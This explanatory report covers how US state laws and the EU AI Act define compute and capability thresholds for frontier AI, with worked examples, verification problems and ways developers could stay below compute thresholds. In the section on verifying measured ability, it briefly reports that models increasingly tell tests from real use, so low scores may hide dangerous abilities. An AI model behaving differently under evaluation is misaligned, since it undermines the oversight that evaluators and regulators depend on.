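# How AI laws define capability thresholds, and whether outsiders can verify them

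## What is a capability threshold, and what does crossing one trigger?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer commits to adding stronger safeguards. Many thresholds concern weapons. For example, a developer might promise tighter security around a model and stricter controls on its use once the model can give a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Developers set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published documents that explain how they assess and manage severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

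Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and in most of the world they still are. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made them a legal duty for the largest developers. Those developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law). The law doesn't set thresholds itself, but requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have adopted very similar laws, though the Illinois framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that use the most compute to test them and to mitigate "systemic risks" (Koessler, Schuett and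 Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

A few terms recur in all of these documents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An evaluation is a test of what the model can do. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline, such as the same person with a search engine. Developers report the results in a system card, which they publish with the model. In Illinois, a system card can also include the transparency report that developers must publish before deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

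In an audit, an independent party checks what the developer did. The auditor may read test records and interview staff without testing the model. Illinois is the first US state to require audits, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue must commission one every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### One model, three thresholds

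"Threshold" can mean the number in a law that determines who has duties, the law's definition of the harm, or the developer's own trigger for safeguards. Northmere, a hypothetical company used here to show how these differ, earns $2 billion a year and has trained a model, N-3, with 3 × 10^26 operations.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the two thresholds that determine whether SB 53 applies to Northmere. N-3 is a frontier model because its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and Northmere is a large frontier developer because its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. (N-3 is also well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.) These are coverage thresholds, and crossing them in California brings documentation and disclosure duties. According to the summary in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), Northmere has to publish a framework, post a report before it releases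 N-3, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Neither threshold depends on testing the model, so these duties apply even if N-3 turns out to be harmless.

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", broadly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statutory text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists the ways in which the model has to contribute, such as expert-level assistance with a weapon. N-3 cannot cross this harm threshold in a test, because the harm has to happen in the real world. The definition determines which dangers Northmere's framework has to address. These include help with a pathogen but not defamatory articles, however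 many N-3 writes.

Northmere's own staff wrote the capability threshold in the company's framework. Under this threshold, the company will add safeguards before release if a model gives a person with basic training in biology meaningful help towards making a dangerous pathogen. To test whether N-3 crosses it, Northmere runs an uplift study with two groups of biology graduates. In the group with only the internet, 20% finish a planning task, compared with 35% in the group that also has N-3. The framework doesn't set a number for "meaningful", but Northmere's managers decide that the difference of 15 percentage points is meaningful. The company then adds filters on biology questions and tightens security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

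They could have reached the same result without deciding that N-3 had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In practice, failing to show that a model is below the threshold can trigger the safeguards.

Northmere, not the state, chose both the capability threshold and the safeguards, but SB 53 requires it to follow them and imposes civil penalties for violations. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as very light-touch and reliant on transparency to produce safety. It also calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A model can meet the law's coverage threshold without meeting a capability threshold, or the reverse. A developer may have a full set of disclosure duties for a harmless model,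 while a model that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations might pass Northmere's biology threshold and still not count as a frontier model in California.

### Capability and risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. The two are often confused. For example, Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability.

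Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks between those figures, operators commonly have to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

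To apply anything of the kind to N-3, Northmere would need to know more than the model's test scores. Suppose that two groups a year worldwide attempt a biological attack, and that each has a 0.10% chance of success without N-3 and a 0.15% chance with it. (The company and these numbers are invented.) The model then adds 2 × (0.0015 − 0.0010) = 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. If there is only one attempt every fifty years, the same model with the same scores adds one in a hundred thousand years. Northmere cannot find out how many attempts to expect by testing N-3. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

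This is their main reason for not basing decisions on risk thresholds yet. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit has a motive to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to decide how to weigh lives against the benefits of the technology. Regulators elsewhere have not agreed on how to do this. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

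They still want companies to set risk thresholds, because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for managers to justify accepting whatever risk is estimated, and because the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens can be measured in the same unit. They propose that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses to make day-to-day decisions. Risk estimates should inform where the threshold is set but not determine it.

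*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view. It describes capability thresholds as a compromise, more closely tied to the danger than training compute is and easier to measure than risk. However, a capability threshold alone leaves out how people will use the system after release, including facts such as N-3's two groups of attackers a year.

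### Rules and standards

Some thresholds are numbers and others are descriptions, a choice lawyers have long discussed as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, which a driver can apply by looking at the dashboard. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides what it required after the driver has acted. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create because lawmakers must settle the content beforehand. Standards cost more to interpret and apply, both for the people who must obey them and for those who later judge their conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out at little cost what it requires.

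The 10^26 figure is a rule. Legislators had to pick a number knowing that any choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed number lets Northmere work out before training whether SB 53 will apply, which helps a company planning a very expensive project. It also gives outsiders a definite figure to check. The drawback is that a compute threshold can cover the wrong models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it may miss smaller models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign ones, and considers such a threshold at best an initial filter.

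"Meaningful help towards making a dangerous pathogen" is a standard, and there is a good case for using one here. Nobody could have listed in 2023 the tests that would matter for the models of 2026. A detailed rule is worth writing only if people will apply it many times to similar cases, and frontier models are few and differ from one another. A standard can also cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. But someone has to decide what it means in practice, and the arrangement under SB 53 is odder than in the driving case. The developer interprets its own wording, about its own model, before a release from which it expects to earn money, and a court or regulator reviews that interpretation only later, if at all.

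Including a number in a law does not by itself make the law a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is decided. California's definition of catastrophic risk contains two exact figures, 50 people and $1 billion, yet someone must still judge case by case whether a risk was "foreseeable". Northmere could likewise replace "meaningful" with a threshold of ten percentage points of uplift on its planning task. Outsiders could check that much more easily, but the company would have a reason to pick an easy baseline or an unrepresentative task, and the figure would not measure dangers that the task does not cover.

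### Four claims an outsider may have to verify

When Northmere says that it has handled N-3 properly, it is making several claims at once. An external reviewer, whether an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator, may have to verify any of these:

1. The compute figure: N-3 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. This has a right answer, but the records of which chips ran for how long are in Northmere's hands. SB 53 lists the "external verifiability" of whether a developer or model is covered as a consideration, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.
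2. The model's measured ability: N-3 raises the completion rate from 20% to 35%. A reviewer needs the raw results, or better, the model itself, and has to ask whether the test brought out everything N-3 can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a low score may hide a dangerous ability.
3. Compliance with the framework: Northmere ran the tests it had promised and added the safeguards it had promised. A compliance review compares conduct with a document. The Illinois audit is of this kind, and the auditor must report on the developer's "substantial compliance or material deviations", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
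4. The adequacy of the threshold: "meaningful help" is the right place to draw the line, and the safeguards behind it are strong enough. An adequacy review has to take a view on how much risk is acceptable, which no test score or company record can supply. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide that.

Verifying one of these claims proves little about the others. Suppose Northmere had set its threshold so high that new safeguards applied only to a model that could design a finished weapon unaided. N-3 would fall far below that threshold, Northmere would not have to add any safeguards, and an honest auditor could report full compliance.

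### What experts wanted from thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists questions like these in September and October 2024, about a year before SB 53 became law. The team came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy observatory. They invited 379 people, including 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

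Survey participants agreed most strongly that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors, a statement that averaged 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds averaged 1.54. Support for numerical thresholds was much weaker. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, averaged 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Whether some thresholds should use training compute averaged 0.28 and divided participants more than any other statement. Participants therefore wanted outsiders to be able to check thresholds but showed little enthusiasm for the kind that is easiest to check. It is easy to agree that thresholds should be verifiable, and the survey had no question about what respondents would give up to make them so.

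Of the options for who should set thresholds, participants most strongly rejected AI companies acting alone (−1.43). California later did something close to this with capability thresholds. Participants also opposed governments acting alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08). To verify whether a system had crossed a threshold, they favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

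People from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their background, leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). They were also less concerned about the limits of current model evaluations. The sample is small, and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They also concede that the survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have implied that they are. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, three named external verifiability as an advantage of compute thresholds, and 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. The experts agreed fairly broadly (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability.

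## Which models do the laws cover, and how do they count training compute?

AI laws now in force or soon to take effect use three main figures for training compute. In the European Union, more than 10^23 operations is a sign that a model is "general-purpose", and more than 10^25 triggers the rules on systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, which they took from a federal order that is no longer in force.

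| Text | Figure | What crossing it means | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | 10^23 operations | Probably a general-purpose AI model | No fixed date |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 operations | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk | No fixed date |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | None (revoked in January 2025) |
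| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2029 |

### The European figures

Under *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, the EU's test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it has these capabilities unless the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) shows otherwise.

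The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works in practice. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies reserve chips and money long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and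 explains how it arrived at that number. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider still has to keep tracking the total during training and after release. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission about a model over the threshold, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It carries the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission also advises it to include the model's architecture, its size and details of its training data. Safeguards don't support the argument because, in the Commission's view, even good filters only help to manage a model's systemic risks and don't remove them. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day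 it informs the provider, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change or the information it relied on turns out to have been misleading.

This exception should become easier to use over time. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and a model that only just passes 10^25 falls further behind the leading models each year. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, was above 10^25, and the provider of a new model with the same ability would now have a strong case that it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria other than compute.

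The lower European threshold, 10^23 operations, comes from the guidelines, not the Act. It helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and so whether its provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Besides exceeding this threshold, the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting both criteria only indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech meets both, but it isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't meet the second criterion because it generates none of the listed outputs.

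The Commission chose 10^23 operations as typical for a model with about a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) and a large amount of data. Training its eight reference models took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, an almost ninefold range among models of broadly similar size. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines used 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

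### The American figure

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The states kept the general threshold but not the biological one.

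California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, sets a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counted together, and applies it only to foundation models. The law defines these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so it does not cover weather models, whatever their size. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

Law-firm summaries of New York's RAISE Act disagree because the state rewrote it. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the 2025 text, under which a model needed both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. That text also covered some models made by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with one that has no cost test and does not mention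 distillation. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment as the final version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the current test. Anyone relying on an older summary could wrongly conclude that New York covers a distilled model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, or that it exempts a model above 10^26 because its compute cost less than $100 million.

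A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes that amount in 2027 becomes large in 2028. Smaller frontier developers don't need a safety framework, but they still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report when they release a model.

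California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue, so a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a model at ten times the compute threshold without becoming a large developer. In New York, such a laboratory would also escape the main civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

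A US developer can't argue, as it could in Europe, that its model is unremarkable despite exceeding the compute threshold. The state laws also don't let any agency designate a dangerous model for coverage if it was trained with less than 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that addressing this might require another law.

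### Doing the arithmetic

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words on which the model trains. For a dense language model, in which every parameter works on every token, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters go into the formula.

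Suppose that Northmere, the hypothetical company introduced earlier, had trained a model called N-2 before N-3. N-2 has 400 billion parameters, and its pre-training used 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

N-2 passed the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through pre-training. Its total pre-training compute was 4% below the US threshold.

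Northmere then improves N-2 with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. This takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the pre-training total. Whether N-2 is now a frontier model depends on whether this later training counts.

Training after the original run counts toward the total. The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds the compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data.) California and New York have the same rule. N-2's total is therefore 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though its size and pre-training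 data haven't changed.

The state laws don't explain what "computing for" reinforcement learning includes, which can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose that, in a smaller reinforcement learning run, N-2 generated 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and Northmere trained it on all of them. The training step would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.96 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, which would add 1.2 × 10^24 and raise the total to 1.008 × 10^26. The natural reading is that both steps count, since reinforcement learning can't happen without the attempts. New York's new AI office could settle the question in that state, because it has the power to make rules.

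The EU guidelines are much more detailed. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it uses a model to generate private training data, it counts the compute used to generate all of it, including data it discards. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the training compute of each. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly updated the model's parameters.

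Several things stay out of the European total:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- synthetic data that anyone can download
- failed experiments that taught the staff something but whose results went no further
- separate models used to score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of the stronger model in distillation, which leaves one of the ways round the figure

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines apply this method to a small model trained on Nvidia H100 chips, using a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, N-2's pre-training would take about 22,500 H100s running for 100 days. Northmere can check its figures by comparing the results of the two methods. An outsider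 who knew the size of the data centre and the dates of the run could attempt the same calculation.

Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it to be accurate to within 30%, and asks for a record of the assumptions behind it. For N-2's pre-training, that margin gives a range of 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The state laws set a precise threshold but no margin of error, and whether a model near that threshold is covered depends on choices the laws leave open.

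### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build products on models that someone else trained. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so companies modifying large models would have reached a fixed number with less data.

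A third of N-2's training compute, including reinforcement learning, is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A software company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt N-2 stays well below that limit. But if Northmere keeps N-2's training compute secret and the software company can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification then makes the software company the provider of a model with systemic risk, with its own duty to notify the Commission. Northmere's secrecy thus lowers the limit for its customers by about nine-tenths. Few companies use that much compute to adapt a model today, and the Commission describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

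The American statutes have no such fraction, so the answer depends on how their definitions fit together. If a small company fine-tunes a copy of N-3, the new version seems to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. That doesn't make the company a frontier developer. California and New York reserve that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the figure, and this company used almost none. Illinois has a shorter definition, covering anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That probably leads to the same result, though the wording doesn't make clear whose computing power has to meet those specifications. The case is clearer for a company that only hosts a model or builds applications on it, which Davis Wright Tremaine confirms is not a frontier developer in New York.

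### Why legislators chose compute

With a compute threshold, legislators don't have to list dangerous abilities. The Commission considered a similar list for its definition of general-purpose models and concluded that specifying capabilities and tasks precisely wasn't feasible. Compute is a single quantity that developers already have reason to track. It also combines the size of the model with the amount of data, so legislators need one threshold instead of two.

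The US definitions also rely on a company's ability to estimate compute from its plans. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, perhaps months before anyone can test the model. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and how complicated it is to find out.

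Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's ability, citing its link to benchmark performance. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold keeps most small organisations out of scope without a separate exemption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, and at the time only a handful of companies were developing such models.

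The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one, which only creates some paperwork for the developer. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny under these laws unless the Commission designates it.

### Have the figures changed, and how many models exceed them?

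A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, training runs grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grew at that rate, they would become ten times bigger in just under two years, which equals the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. More and more models would cross each threshold, including models well behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, because models as capable as those the law first covered begin to appear below it.

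The review procedures tend to favour raising the compute thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU's thresholds must "reflect the state of the art". Both instructions compare a model with its rivals. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as able to in 2030, but by then a higher threshold might exclude newer models with the same ability. Excluding them may be reasonable if defences have improved, but neither law makes that a condition for raising the threshold.

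In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act under the AI Act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. It can change the 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule more easily because both are guidance. The state agencies can recommend a new figure, but legislators would have to amend the statute to adopt it. California's department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

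The main figures have not changed so far. Article 51 still had 10^25 in the version consolidated to July 27, 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act. The American figure has been 10^26 since the 2023 executive order. California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

The number of models above each threshold is less certain. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known laboratories, they searched benchmarks and leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models already known to exceed 10^25. Epoch thus had to use ability to find candidates for high compute, whereas the laws use compute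 as a stand-in for ability. An efficient model with a good score could therefore appear to have used more training compute than it did.

The total has probably risen since then, given the growth in computing power. Fewer models exceed 10^26 than 10^25, but it is hard to establish how many. New York's AI office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the list will name companies, not models. Outsiders also have trouble working out the number themselves, because the formula requires parameter counts and dataset sizes, which developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold, according to Stanford HAI.

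## Can a compute threshold be avoided, and can outsiders check the figure?

A developer can keep a capable model below a compute threshold without hiding anything, because some ways of improving a model add little or nothing to the total that the law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model, model expansion, and heavy use of compute when the model is run. When the paper was written, Executive Order 14110 still set the American threshold. The newer counting rules have closed some of the gaps it identified.

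### Fine-tuning

Suppose a law counts only the original training run. A developer could stop that run at 8 × 10^25 operations, then continue training on general data for another 4 × 10^25 and call the second part fine-tuning. The model would have been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but only 8 × 10^25 would count. The executive order didn't say whether the second part counted.

Under the current EU and Illinois rules, it does, though Illinois is less clear about work by another company. An earlier version of the Illinois bill said that an unaffiliated person who modifies a frontier model is a frontier developer if they meet the definition for the modified version. It also said that the original developer is not responsible for such versions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deletes both provisions, which leaves these cases to the general definition.

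Pistillo and Villalobos propose a narrower fix than the Illinois rule. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one go or in total. They get this number from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. Error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. Northmere's N-2, whose reinforcement learning took about 5% of its pre-training compute, would stay below 10^26 under this rule but exceeds it under the Illinois rule.

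They wanted a high bar because nearly every model is fine-tuned, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) favors leaving later training out of the count, partly because it was then such a small share of the total. But the paper also reports that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Even if a rule counts every fine-tuning operation, a model's compute total may therefore rise by only 1% while its ability rises by far more.

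### Reusing an existing model

Distillation passes ability from a stronger "teacher" model to a new "student". Reinforcement learning has two related techniques, called kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, the student may surpass its teacher, while reincarnation uses previously trained agents to speed up the training of a new one. In each case, the new model benefits from compute used earlier on a different model.

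Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving in training compute at up to about tenfold, but their evidence for a saving that large in language models is limited. Some of their distillation examples compare model sizes rather than training compute, and their tenfold figures for kickstarting and reincarnation come from reinforcement-learning agents. In their plotted comparison of language models, the best distilled models used 60% less compute to match ordinary models, a 2.5-fold saving.

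Even so, the counting rules leave developers plenty of room to stay under a threshold. Suppose that N-2, with its 400 billion parameters, generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Northmere then trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new data, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The EU counts both steps but not N-2's own training, so the student's total is 7.6 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text counts later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but the student is a new model, so N-2's training probably doesn't count there either.

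Northmere would still be a frontier developer in Illinois because it trained N-2, but a rival that bought access to N-2 and trained a student model on its answers would not. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher model, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases. How well this works depends on whether regulators look for unreleased models.

They suggest that a law could either cover every student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The teacher rule follows the source of the ability more closely, but a regulator would have to establish which model produced the training data. The lower threshold would cover too many models if reuse reduces the compute needed by a factor closer to 2.5 than 10.

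### Expanding a smaller model

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model. The larger model learns faster than one built from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this reduced training compute by 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the best result they cite for a language model is about 60%. Many of the experiments used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

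Suppose a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, expands it, and uses 7 × 10^25 more on the larger version. The total is above 10^26, although neither run reaches that figure alone. Under the EU guidelines, both runs count, because a provider must include the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on. The total would probably be the same in Illinois, where "other material modifications" also count.

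Adding up the compute from every run doesn't help if expansion reduces the total. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model as capable as one trained from scratch with 1.6 × 10^26 operations would need only 8 × 10^25 in total. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore apply a lower threshold to expanded models of 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. Legislators would then be writing a fixed saving into law, although the saving differs between methods and will change as developers improve them.

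### Using more compute for each answer

A trained model can also do better if it works longer on each request, for instance by writing a thousand solutions and submitting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

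Neither the EU nor Illinois counts this compute towards the threshold, unless, in the EU, the provider turns the answers into private training data. The proposed repair is to convert the extra compute per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In the example given, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10^15 per request where 10^11 would be normal, and the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. (Pistillo and Villalobos call this increase three orders of magnitude, but it is four. They offer the example only as an illustration.)

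They doubt that many developers would use this route, because it makes every request more expensive. That is a good reason for a company with millions of users, but it is less reassuring about a single user who is willing to pay for one good answer to a dangerous question. Another problem with the fix is that the same model would be above or below the threshold depending on how long someone lets it run. Evaluators face a similar problem, since a model's test score also depends on how long it runs.

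### The weaker link between compute and ability

Compute can become a worse guide to ability even when nobody is trying to avoid a law. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

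Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. Then the techniques behind "reasoning" models made later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer using the older approach might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same performance. These are rough estimates from limited data, and the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

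The explanation is commercial. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Heim and Koessler had argued that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because efficiency improves gradually. A tenfold saving within a year of a new technique is faster than this argument assumes, and it shows how a threshold can stop covering the most capable models even when no developer exploits a loophole.

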